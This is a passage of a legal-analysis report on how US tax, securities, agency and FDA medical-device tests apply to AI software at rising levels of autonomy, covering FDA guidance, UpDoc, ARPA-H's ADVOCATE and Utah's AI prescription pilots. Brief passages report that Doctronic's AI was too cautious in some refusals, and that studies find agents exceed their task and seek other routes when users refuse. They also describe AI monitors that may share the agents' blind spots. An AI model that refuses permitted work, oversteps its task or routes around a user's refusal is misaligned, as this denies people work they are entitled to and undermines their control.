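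Few developers will give up control so completely. Someone has to pay for the computing, renew the account with the model's supplier and choose a replacement when the supplier retires the model. Whoever does this affects the results more than the insurance company's clerks did, so a court would probably consider them a promoter or third party.

A fixed program is a harder case for regulators than an AI agent. If the code always buys the same two assets in equal amounts, the work after the sale is mechanical, and only the choice of formula was managerial. *Life Partners* would then support the developer's position, and *Mutual Benefits* would support the SEC's.

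### The household assistant in the four settings

The advice and discretion tests apply to a family's own account. For the *Howey* test, suppose instead that several families pool their savings and the assistant has the same powers over the pool.

| Setting | Is the supplier an investment adviser? | Does the supplier have investment discretion? | Is a share in the pool a security? |
|---|---|---|---|
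| 1. Answers or calculates on request | No, if it only works out what a deposit would grow to | No | Probably not, if the families choose the investments together |
| 2. Recommends and waits for approval | Yes | No on paper, but arguable if the family approves everything unread | Only if the families' approval is a formality |
| 3. Acts alone inside fixed limits | Probably not, if it only buys the two funds the family named | No | Probably not, if the families chose the funds |
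| 4. Receives a goal and chooses its own actions | Yes | Yes | Probably |

The supplier becomes an adviser in setting 2, when the assistant first proposes a purchase that suits this family, and the monthly fee is its compensation. In setting 3 the assistant trades without asking but gives no advice, because the family has already chosen the funds. If the assistant helped them choose, that help makes the supplier an adviser, whatever happens afterwards.

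Whether the families' interests in the setting 2 pool are securities depends on whether the families actually use their power to refuse proposals. In *Williamson v. Tucker* (1981), a federal appeals court held that partners with formal control can still hold securities if they are too inexperienced to use that control or cannot do without a particular manager. Families that approve forty proposals a week without reading them would be in a similar position.

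Appeals courts disagree about whether setting 4 is an investment contract if each family keeps its own account. Some require investors to share in a common pool, while others find it enough that each investor's fortunes depend on the manager. SEC Rule 3a-4 removes most of the risk for managers who fit each account to the client's situation and let the client impose reasonable restrictions. The same personal treatment that makes the supplier an adviser therefore helps it avoid having sold the family a security.

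## When does medical software become a regulated device?

Suppliers of tax and trading software usually want the law to treat their product as a mere tool, but in medicine the law regulates the tool itself. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device, roughly, as an instrument, machine or similar article that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long applied this definition to software. A supplier can keep some software for doctors outside the definition by leaving the decisions to the doctors.

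A device maker must register with the FDA, follow quality rules for design and production, and report injuries the device may have caused. The FDA also sorts devices into three classes by risk, and makers of moderate-risk and high-risk devices generally need its permission before selling them.

### The exclusion for decision support

In December 2016 Congress excluded some software from the definition through the 21st Century Cures Act, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the older statute. The FDA explains how it reads the exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 29 January and that binds neither companies nor courts. Software must meet all four conditions:

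1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
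4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The first two conditions concern the data the software handles. The FDA treats a single laboratory glucose result as medical information, but a stream of readings from a glucose monitor as a pattern. Software that only turns signals from electrodes into a heart tracing is therefore a device, even though it recommends nothing. Software that lists chemotherapy drugs for a patient can fall outside the definition if it works from a diagnosis that a pathologist has confirmed.

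The other two conditions concern whether the doctor or the software makes the decision. Under the third condition, the FDA accepts software that informs or influences a doctor's judgment, but not software that its maker intends "to replace or direct" that judgment. A program may list and rank treatments for an irregular heartbeat, but it fails this condition if it gives a specific diagnosis or an instruction to use a particular treatment.

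Sometimes only one treatment makes sense, and a list would have to include bad options to qualify. In that case the FDA uses enforcement discretion, meaning the software is still a device but the agency does not intend to enforce the rules against its maker. One FDA example is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic after considering the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Like the SEC staff's no-action letters, this policy concerns enforcement and does not change the statute.

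When two drugs would both be reasonable, a small difference in what a program displays can determine whether it is a device. A program that names only the better drug is a device that the FDA may regulate, while one that lists both with the better drug first can avoid that classification. The doctor may well prescribe the same drug either way, but the list at least shows that there was a choice.

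### The same score for the next 24 hours

Time matters as much as the form of the output. In one of the FDA's paired examples, a program estimates a patient's risk of a future heart attack, stroke or similar event from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to regulate this program unless it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. It draws a similar line between software that recommends a course of care for chronic back pain and software that does so for back pain after an accident.

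The FDA considers that software for urgent decisions fails the condition on independent review, because a doctor warned that a patient may have a heart attack tonight has to act and probably cannot check the basis for the warning first. With a long-term risk score, the doctor can look up the studies behind it, question the patient and wait for another test.

The FDA bases its reasoning on automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. A doctor may follow wrong advice, or may fail to act because the software gave no prompt. The agency expects both errors to become more common under time pressure.

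For less urgent decisions, the FDA recommends that the maker tell doctors what the software is for, which information it uses, how the maker developed and tested it, and what is missing from the patient's record. In two more examples, programs for cancer and depression rank approved treatments by comparing the patient with a database of clinical studies. Apart from the disease, they differ only in what they tell doctors. The cancer program shows the full reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient, so it can fall outside the definition of a device. The depression program does neither, so it is a device.

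A language model could meet this condition more easily than the SEC staff's condition for trading apps, which requires software parameters that outsiders can verify. The FDA asks for enough information to judge a recommendation, not for rules that predict it, and it lists machine learning among the methods a maker may describe. A model might qualify if it quotes the relevant guideline and shows which facts about the patient match it. But a model can also write a persuasive justification for a bad choice, so the doctor needs to read the guideline itself as well as the model's account of it.

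The condition is that doctors be able to review the software's recommendations, whether or not they do. Under the FDA's guidance, software does not become a device just because a doctor accepts every suggestion unread, provided that its maker designed it for a doctor who would check. By contrast, Chang's theory of software suppliers as agents depends partly on whether recruiters ever reject a recommendation.

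### Advice to patients and the maker's intention

Congress limited the exclusion to software for health care professionals, a group that includes nurses and pharmacists as well as doctors. The FDA concludes that software that gives medical recommendations to patients or their carers is a device. Its examples include a program that calculates how much insulin a diabetic patient should inject before a meal. The program is a device even though the patient can ignore the number, just as a doctor could.

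The difference makes sense because most patients cannot judge a treatment recommendation by reading the studies behind it. It also means that keeping a human in charge of the decision does not exempt software for patients from device status. Under other policies, however, the FDA does not enforce the rules against some low-risk apps.

Device status also depends on what the maker intends the software to do, so two products with the same abilities can have different legal status. An activity tracker that measures heart rate is not a device if nobody intends or markets it for a medical purpose. A photograph taken for another reason becomes a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose.

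General chatbots benefit most from this rule. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that they fall outside the FDA's oversight, although people use them for medical questions. More than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, according to an OpenAI disclosure cited by the law firm Steptoe, which also notes that the FDA has not authorised any AI device for mental health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not their suppliers market them for health.

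His proposal addresses a real weakness in a test based on what the seller promotes. As with AVCO's trading signals, a supplier can avoid regulation by promising less. But a test based on actual use would classify almost any program that can answer a question, including a search engine, as a device. A middle course would count uses that the supplier knows are common and has designed its product to handle, as when it trains a chatbot to ask about symptoms.

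### The FDA's two-axis framework

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI. Its proposal measures autonomy more directly than the exclusion does. The agency would assess each function of a product on two scales, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance.

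The first scale is what the function does. It runs from giving information that does not direct anyone, to giving information that directs an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting fully autonomously. The second scale is the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The FDA would expect more evidence as a function moves up either scale.

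The examples show how the two scales interact. Software that only supplies information is low-risk when it suggests hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy, but high-risk when it advises someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital or tells a patient how to adjust their long-acting insulin. Among autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat ranks below ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

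The FDA treats how far software directs its user as a matter of degree, and judges it by the substance of the output. A chatbot that tells a patient to double a dose is just as directive if it adds "talk to your doctor". A function may also rank higher when patients use it, since they are less able to notice an error. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency also asks whether this applies to generalist doctors who use software meant for specialists.

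The agency also proposes testing these products somewhat like medical trainees. A maker would first run the finished product, not just the underlying model, through up to ten kinds of benchmark, covering areas such as knowledge, dosing arithmetic, recognising emergencies and answering repeated questions consistently. Sending every patient to the emergency department would count as a failure, as would sending too few.

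According to Innolitics's summary, one benchmark, for AI agents, would require the maker to show that the agent plans within safe limits, notices when a tool returns an error, and stops for a human check before any action that cannot be undone. This last requirement would bring back a human decision where autonomy is most dangerous. It may be hard to apply to prescriptions, because a patient can cancel an order at the pharmacy but cannot undo a dose already taken.

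After the benchmarks, the maker would confirm the results in clinical settings. This could involve old patient records, a "shadow deployment" in which the software runs in a clinic without affecting care, or a full clinical study. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the maker monitored the product closely afterwards.

### What the discussion paper leaves open

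The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* changes no rules. The agency says on its web page that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not address whether the FDA has the legal power to adopt these ideas. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the testing proposals fit existing procedures but the monitoring proposals may need new powers. She also reports that the FDA has been reluctant in practice to accept less evidence before sale in exchange for monitoring afterwards, although older guidance allows it.

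The framework also does not determine what counts as a device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls this a threshold question for developers and says nobody yet knows how the two scales match the three existing device classes. A supplier can make little use of a risk ranking until it knows whether the law covers its product. Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years, since the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and key guidance only years later.

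The comment period ended on 19 October 2026. Innolitics had announced that it would file a comment in favour of relying more on monitoring. It argues that a study before sale measures one frozen version of a product, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The argument is sound for products that change often, though Innolitics' clients would also save money. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the attention to monitoring. She added that suppliers should keep their products working well over time but, in her experience, do not always do so.

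Monitoring matters more when a company builds a medical product on another firm's language model, because that firm may update the model. The FDA asks how makers should detect such updates, and whether model developers would voluntarily file confidential information about their models with the agency.

### UpDoc, a conversation around a calculator

The closest the FDA has come to clearing an AI agent is UpDoc, a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes. The agency cleared it on 23 December 2025 as "substantially equivalent" to an older insulin calculator called d-Nav, so the maker did not have to run a clinical trial. According to the documents in FDA (2025), the app works as follows:

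1. A doctor or other clinician selects the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood sugar and the rule for changing the dose.
2. The patient reports blood sugar, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by typing, in a chat or by voice.
3. The software applies the clinician's rule and tells the patient the next dose. Unless the clinician decides otherwise, it can change a dose by no more than 20%.
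4. If the patient reports a symptom that the clinician's plan does not cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

The app is a device because it instructs patients, even though a professional sets the treatment plan. In tax law, the seller of a program counts as the preparer of a customer's return because the seller wrote the program's rules. The app's maker is the regulated party even though someone else chose the rules.

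FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lets the maker add languages, insulin products and new ways of entering data without asking the agency for permission again. But every change must preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning that the same readings must always lead to the same dose.

It is less clear whether the FDA has cleared a language model. UpDoc announced in June 2026 that its cleared software uses language models to talk to patients. The FDA's public documents mention a "Conversation Service" but no language model. In September a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI. Both statements could be true if officials do not count a model that only collects data. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and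 LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) points out that the company's announcement may also have concerned a different version of the product.

If a language model handles the conversation, the main danger is that it will pass on the wrong facts. For example, a patient who takes 20 units of insulin and has a target range of 80 to 130 might say "one fifteen," and the software might record 150. A reading of 115 needs no change in dose, but a series of readings like 150 could lead the rule to raise it. The fixed calculation's 20% limit would not prevent the error, but it would hold the increase to four units.

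### Agents that would adjust treatment themselves

In January 2026 the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a federal agency that funds ambitious medical research, announced ADVOCATE, a programme for AI agents that manage heart disease. The agents would connect to patients' records, schedule appointments and "write and modify prescriptions", according to the American Hospital Association (2026).

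ARPA-H has since chosen teams for the four-year, $62.7 million programme. Three companies, including UpDoc, will build agents for patients with heart failure, and Stanford University will build a second AI system to monitor those agents. ARPA-H's programme page, *ADVOCATE*, describes the future system as "a new, digital member of the clinical care team", but the companies must apply for FDA authorisation of their agents as devices within 24 months of their contracts.

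UpDoc's design for the programme suggests that even these agents will leave the final decision to rules written by clinicians. A language model will propose actions, and the rules will check each one against approved protocols before the system carries it out. The agent would rank as highly autonomous on the FDA's scale because no person approves each change. Its freedom would still be closer to setting 3 of the household assistant than to setting 4, since clinicians would decide in advance which changes are acceptable.

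Stanford's overseer would filter out unusual cases, apply rules to the rest and send the hardest to an AI system that investigates them in depth. Such an overseer could examine every case, which no doctor has time to do. But it may miss the same errors as the agents it watches if both run on similar models. ARPA-H has hired Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory to evaluate the programme independently.

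### Who may practise medicine?

FDA clearance allows a company to sell a product, but it does not allow anyone to practise medicine, which US states regulate by licensing people. An AI system that renews or writes prescriptions directly raises the question of whether software is practising medicine without a licence. That question hardly arises with UpDoc, because a licensed clinician prescribes the insulin and sets the plan.

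Utah has gone furthest. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for companies that test new products, and in early 2026 it let Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes the system as an autonomous AI agent that renews prescriptions for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The state's terms allow the system to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs for up to 90 days, but not to start new treatment, change a treatment plan or handle controlled drugs (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*).

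Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and afterwards a sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months, when doctors still reviewed every case:

- The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing doctor agreed in 91% of those.
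- In the other cases the first doctor asked for more information and a second doctor looked. At least one of the two approved 97% of the AI's recommendations.
- When the AI refused on clinical grounds, doctors agreed in 69% of cases and found it too cautious in the rest.

For every hundred requests, the AI would have renewed about two that neither doctor approved. These figures come from Doctronic's own doctors, who relied on information the AI had gathered, so the figures would not show whether there were questions the AI should have asked but didn't. The state has started an independent review.

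In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of the programme, which it had learned of only after the system was live. State officials replied that they vet companies' safety plans thoroughly, and they later formed a working group with the Board. The dispute is about authority as well as safety, because a licensing board can examine, discipline and suspend a doctor, but Doctronic's AI holds no licence to take away.

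Federal law is another obstacle, because it requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer the drug, and a state can waive only its own rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that neither state nor federal law technically allows AI to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA had signalled it would not intervene. A system that decides whether a patient should continue a drug probably also meets the definition of a device. The pilot therefore depends on federal officials choosing not to act, and a new administration could reverse that choice.

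In October 2026 Utah moved from renewals to first prescriptions when it approved a Nolla Health system that prescribes acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of review by doctors. The state approved two other pilots at the same time, one for refills and one for pelvic floor therapy plans, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). A first prescription is a larger step than a renewal because no doctor has already judged that the drug suits the patient. Acne is a relatively safe condition to start with, although some acne drugs can seriously harm an unborn child.

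The Healthy Technology Act, a bill Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe if the state has authorised it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the technology. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act of September 2025 is broader and would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Schweikert's bill is more careful because it would require separate judgments about the product and about who may prescribe.

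Other states are enforcing the boundary. Pennsylvania sued the chatbot company Character.AI in May 2026 for practising medicine without a licence, alleging that its chatbots posed as licensed psychiatrists and that one gave an invalid licence number (Steptoe). Illinois and Rhode Island have banned therapy by AI. Pharmacists must themselves judge whether a prescription is proper, and Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* raises the question of how that duty applies when AI made the decision.

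### From a draft order to a placed order

The exclusion and the two-axis framework give different kinds of answer as software does more of a doctor's work. An example is a program that a doctor uses to decide what to add when a patient's blood pressure is still too high on one drug.

If the program lists three suitable drugs and shows the guideline behind them, it can fall outside the definition of a device. If it drafts an order for one of the three and waits for a signature, it has given a specific treatment output. The maker would then have to argue that no other drug was appropriate, which fails here because the program found three suitable drugs. The maker could still cite one of the FDA's more generous examples, a program that drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment, including possible drugs, for a doctor to revise and finalise. The result may depend on whether the doctor is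 prompted to revise the draft or only to sign it.

A program that places an order unless the doctor objects within an hour is a device. Silence is poor evidence that the doctor reviewed anything, and the software has begun to replace the doctor's judgment. A program that places the order and reports afterwards is also a device, because it has replaced that judgment completely.

The exclusion does not distinguish among programs that fall outside it. A program that drafts one order and a program that prescribes alone are both devices, and the difference affects only their class and the evidence the FDA requires. The two-axis framework would separate them, because the first directs an action and the second takes one, but it does not specify where regulation should begin.

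### A conversation that drifts

A maker can test, label or switch off order placing as a separate function, but a conversation is not divided into functions in this way. A doctor might ask a general medical assistant which drugs are suitable for high blood pressure and receive a list with sources, then ask which one it would choose and receive a single name. A few minutes later the patient collapses, and the doctor asks what to do. The same software has answered all three questions, but the first answer can fall outside the definition of a device, the second may be a specific directive, and the third supports an urgent decision.

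The exclusion depends on what the maker intends the software to do, which the maker decides before any conversation begins. A maker could therefore say that it intended only the first kind of answer. That claim would be weak if the product readily gives the other two, and stronger if the maker has trained it to show alternatives and to refuse in emergencies, although refusing can harm a patient who has collapsed.

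Under the FDA's discussion paper, reviewers would examine realistic conversations from start to finish, and one benchmark would test whether a product drifts outside its purpose over many turns. This suits conversational software better than judging one typical answer. When the users are patients, drift matters less to legal status, because an assistant that gives them medical recommendations is a device from the start. Drift still affects risk, because the assistant may move from giving information, such as "your reading is above the usual range", to giving an instruction that a frightened patient may follow, such as "take a second tablet tonight".

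### Prescriptions at home and in the clinic

The household assistant's prescription work is mostly clerical until setting 4. For comparison, the table also includes a program that works for a doctor with about the same freedom.

| Setting | Household assistant | Is it a device? | Program for a doctor | Is it a device? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Answers or calculates on request | Works out when the tablets will run out | Probably not | Lists suitable drugs with sources | No, if the doctor can review the basis |
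| 2. Recommends and waits for approval | Drafts a repeat request | Probably not | Drafts an order for one drug | Usually yes, though the FDA may not enforce the rules if only one drug is appropriate |
| 3. Acts alone inside fixed limits | Requests the same drug and dose when a week's supply is left | Probably not | Changes the dose within the doctor's limits | Yes |
| 4. Receives a goal and chooses its own actions | Decides when to reorder and when to ask the doctor for a change | Yes | Selects the drug and places the order | Yes |

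In settings 1 to 3 the household assistant counts tablets and sends messages, while a doctor or pharmacist decides whether the patient gets the drug. In setting 4 it has to interpret blood pressure readings for a patient to decide when to ask for a change. It still does not prescribe, so its supplier must register it as a device but probably has no problem with medical licensing. That would change if the assistant used a service like Doctronic's and no doctor saw the request.

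The assistant can become a device even in setting 1, the lowest level of autonomy. If the family asks whether it is safe to skip tonight's tablet, and the supplier advertises help with medicines, the answer is medical advice to a patient. An assistant that answers that question even once is more likely to be a device than one that reorders the tablets every month without asking anyone.

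## Which of these tests respond to autonomy, and where does each go wrong?

Most of the tests give a different result in at least one of the household assistant's four settings, but few respond to autonomy itself. The result usually changes because someone other than the family has begun to make the choice that matters, which can happen while the family still approves every action.

### The answers side by side

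In the table, "yes" means the software, its supplier or the trust falls into the legal category named in that row. The trust and pool rows assume that several families combine their savings. The last row concerns a program with about the same freedom that works for a doctor.

| Test | What it measures | Setting 1: answers | Setting 2: waits for approval | Setting 3: acts inside limits | Setting 4: chooses its own actions |
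|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the assistant a legal agent? | Legal personhood | No | No | No | No |
| Does a foreign supplier using rented servers have a taxable presence? | Legal personhood and location | No | No | No | No |
| Has the supplier entered the shop's computers, if the assistant runs in the family's browser? | Location | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Is the supplier a tax return preparer? | Who decided the substance | Usually not | Yes | Probably | Yes |
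| Is the supplier an investment adviser? | Who decided the substance | No | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Is the supplier the family's agent? | Delegated function | No | Only if the family approves without deciding | Probably not | Yes |
| Is the supplier a broker? | Function and pay | No | Probably not | Probably not | Unsettled |
| Is the savings trust a business? | Power granted | No | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
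| Does the supplier have investment discretion? | Power granted and discretion exercised | No | Not on paper | No | Yes |
| Is a share in the savings pool a security? | Discretion exercised | Probably not | Only if approval is a formality | Probably not | Probably |
| Is the assistant an electronic agent? | Human review | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Is the assistant an electronic service for VAT? | Human involvement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
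| Is the supplier a preparer under section 7216? | Intended use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the household assistant a medical device? | Intended use | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| Is the doctor's program a medical device? | Intended use and human review | No, if the doctor can review the basis | Usually yes | Yes | Yes |

### Where the answers change

Four rows never change, because the settings do not affect whether software is a person, who runs the servers, what business the supplier is in or how much work its staff do. The row on entering a shop's computers barely changes, though Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the judges allowed for a different result if an AI agent had greater autonomy.

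Moving from setting 1 to setting 2 changes four answers (on tax preparers, advisers, trusts and doctors' programs), even though the software still cannot act without approval. Moving from setting 3 to setting 4 changes six answers and leaves the broker question open.

The step in between, removing the family's approval, changes only one answer from no to yes, the one on electronic agents. Oddly, it also changes the answers on advisers and trusts from yes back to probably not.

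The reason is that the four settings combine two kinds of freedom, the freedom to choose a fund and the freedom to act. In setting 2 the assistant can propose any fund on the market but can't buy one. In setting 3 it can buy funds, but only the two the family has named. In setting 4 it has both freedoms. The definition of an electronic agent depends on the freedom to act, while most of the other tests that respond to autonomy at all depend on the freedom to choose.

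### What each test leaves out and takes in

A test is *underinclusive* when it leaves out cases its purpose covers, and *overinclusive* when it includes cases outside that purpose. Every test in the comparison has both faults to some degree. The word "possibly" marks the arguable examples below.

| What it measures | Test | Leaves out | Takes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal personhood | Legal agent | An assistant that pays $450 instead of $425 because its supplier has a deal with the seller | A friend who only collects a bicycle that the buyer has already paid for |
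| Legal personhood | Dependent agent in tax treaties | An AI sales agent that negotiates discounts and closes contracts | A local clerk who signs contracts at prices fixed by head office |
| Location | Access to a computer | A supplier whose software picks the shop, if it runs on the family's laptop | Possibly a supplier whose servers order exactly what the family listed |
| Location | Fixed place of business | An online shop on rented cloud capacity | The company's own unattended server, even if hardly any profit belongs to it |
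| Who decided the substance | Tax return preparer | A program that only copies amounts from receipts, and misreads one | A program that files a return with nothing on it but wages and bank interest |
| Who decided the substance | Investment adviser | A newsletter that tells 19,000 readers to buy the same share | A paid calculator that applies a published rule to the customer's age and names a fund |
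| Delegated function | Supplier as agent | The developer of a freely published model with a hidden bias | Possibly a supplier whose software compares applications with a job description, on the employer's own settings |
| Function and pay | Broker | Possibly a supplier that picks and places trades for a flat monthly fee | Possibly a supplier that charges per order for passing on the family's own instructions |
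| Power granted | Business trust | Possibly a trust whose fixed formula sells rising shares every quarter | A trust whose AI agent may trade but never does |
| Power granted and discretion exercised | Investment discretion | An adviser whose client approves every proposal unread | A firm with full authority over an account that it never trades |
| Discretion exercised | Investment contract | Possibly tokens backed by a program that always buys the same two assets | Possibly a developer who can no longer influence the AI manager it sold |
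| Human review | Electronic agent | A basket that the family approved unread | An order for a thousand pizzas |
| Human involvement | Electronic service for VAT | Advice that a consultant copies from an AI into an email | Possibly automated advice that the supplier's accountants rewrite every week |
| Human review | Device, for doctors' software | A program whose first suggestion the doctor always accepts | A program that names one of two suitable drugs and shows the guideline |
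| Intended use | Device, for patients' software | A general chatbot that people consult about suicide | Possibly a health app that only repeats a leaflet's advice on missed tablets |
| Intended use | Section 7216 | Possibly a general chatbot that receives a family's tax papers | A program that runs on the customer's computer and sends nothing back |

Each test goes wrong because of what it measures. Under a test of personhood, a clerk who makes no decisions counts, but software that negotiates does not. Tests of location go wrong because a supplier can move its software to another machine without changing what the software does. A test of the power granted does not measure how anyone uses that power. A test of intended use depends heavily on what the seller says about its product.

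It is harder to tell whether the delegated-function test responds to autonomy. In the Workday ruling, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), Judge Lin wrote that courts consider which function an employer has handed over, not how the agent carries it out. She relied on a 1982 appeals court case about an outside administrator that calculated pensions from life expectancy tables, which led to higher payments for men. The administrator was the employer's agent even though applying a table is highly mechanical work.

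The employer's spreadsheet also applies a criterion mechanically, but it does not make its supplier an agent. The two examples are consistent if the test depends on who supplied the criterion. The employer chose to filter by date of birth, whereas the administrator had taken over responsibility for benefits, including the tables. On that reading, the test is close to the IRS's test for tax software, and the supplier's status does not depend on how sophisticated the software is.

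### A wrong answer or a different question

A test can ignore autonomy without being defective. Section 7216 protects customers' tax data, and a leak does the same damage whether a calculator or an AI agent held the data. The preparer rules and the rules on electronic agents also serve purposes that do not depend on how freely the software acts.

The treaty rule on dependent agents seems the clearest case of a test that fails its own purpose, but whether it does depends on what that purpose is. If countries meant to tax foreign companies where their people live and work, the rule is right not to apply when an AI agent replaces a local saleswoman, because nobody works there any more. If they meant to tax companies that regularly win customers through a local representative, the rule fails. The 2017 addition on people who play "the principal role" leading to contracts supports the second reading,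 because it moved the test's focus from signing contracts towards selling.

The intended-use test fails more clearly in medicine, because a supplier can promise less and so escape a law meant to protect patients. The access test does keep out intruders, but it also rewards suppliers for a technical design that doesn't change how their software treats the shop.

### Settings that change during the work

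Regulators usually want to know a firm's status before it opens for business. But users decide how much freedom an AI agent has, and their choices vary widely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 software developers who use coding agents, which write and run code, to rate how much autonomy they allowed in eleven activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between activities only about 2%. A product's purpose is therefore a poor guide to how much freedom a particular customer gives it.

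The same user can also change the setting halfway through a job. In Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, users can do this with a keyboard shortcut, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). The supplier can change the setting too. In August 2026, Anthropic switched the default for new sessions on several plans to a mode in which a second program, instead of the user, checks each action.

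An ordinary sentence can have the same effect. Suppose the household assistant may buy two named funds, up to $500 a month, and one of the parents types, "If either fund starts to look bad, pick something better." That message moves the assistant from setting 3 to setting 4 without anyone touching a menu, and its supplier becomes an investment adviser with discretion over the account. The supplier therefore has to register in advance for the freest setting it allows, or make the assistant refuse such instructions.

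The trust test works best for software whose autonomy can be switched on later, because a power counts from the day someone holds it. A switch that the trustee could turn would therefore count from the start. The drawback is that a trust pays business tax because of a power that its trustee may never use.

An AI agent may also have more freedom in practice than its settings suggest. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, reports that agents can respect every permission and still go beyond the task, and that they look for another route when a user refuses a request. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals and five commercial agents in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) and found that a permission given in advance may not suit a later situation. A lawyer would not see either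 problem from the settings page alone.

### One model, several regulated jobs

The household assistant does its four jobs with one model. For products of this kind, the FDA's guidance on decision support, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), accepts that one product can combine device and non-device functions, and the agency then assesses the device functions. The definition of an investment adviser, by contrast, depends partly on what business the firm as a whole is in.

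Judging each function separately makes sense when the functions are separate. When a single model performs them all, they share information, and the rules for one job can conflict with the rules for another. Suppose the assistant learns from the family's tax return that they received a $20,000 bonus, and proposes a fund for the money. An investment adviser should know its client's finances, so the proposal is good practice. But the supplier has also used tax return information for a purpose other than the return, which section 7216 can make a crime if the family had not given permission.

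A bank can deal with this by keeping its tax staff and its investment staff apart. The assistant has no such separation unless the supplier builds it, and the family would probably find a divided assistant less useful. Asking for consent solves the legal problem but gives the family one more request to approve.

### Work that passes between suppliers

All the tests are easiest to apply when one supplier is responsible for the software. Suppose instead that the household assistant uses firm C's program to read the family's receipts, then passes the amounts to firm B's tax agent, which prepares the return. C's program misreads a deductible cost of $1,200 as $12,000. B's agent applies the correct rule to that figure, and the assistant files the return. At a tax rate of 22%, the family underpays by $2,376.

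The firm that made the mistake is probably not a tax return preparer, since copying figures is mechanical help. B is a preparer but applied the law correctly, so if it was negligent, it was in not noticing an odd amount. The assistant's supplier only filed the return, though it might count as a preparer if a court treated it as employing B to prepare the return. The definition covers whoever decides how the law applies, but in a chain of suppliers someone else may have made the error.

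A similar problem has come up in the Workday litigation. In filings of 10 November 2026, Workday argued that the applicants' cases are too different to hear together, because the three features they challenge came from two companies that trained them on different data, and because each customer switches the features on and configures them (Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026)). Workday now owns both sets of features, so at least one firm can answer for them, but if the suppliers were independent, each would blame the others.

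A handover can also change the result of the access test partway through a purchase. If the assistant in the family's browser passes the order to a shopping agent on another firm's servers, a different machine contacts the shop, and the family may no longer be the party that gained access. ZwillGen quotes the Ninth Circuit as finding "little to no existing caselaw" on how to allocate responsibility for AI agents, in a case that involved only one supplier.

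Under agency law, an agent who properly appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. If a court accepted that the assistant's supplier was the family's agent, this rule might make the supplier answer for B and C too. The delegated-function test therefore handles chains of delegation better than most of the other tests, at least from the family's point of view.

### Do people check what they approve?

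Several tests give weight to a human decision that comes between the software and the result. Researchers have studied the quality of those decisions mainly among software developers and doctors.

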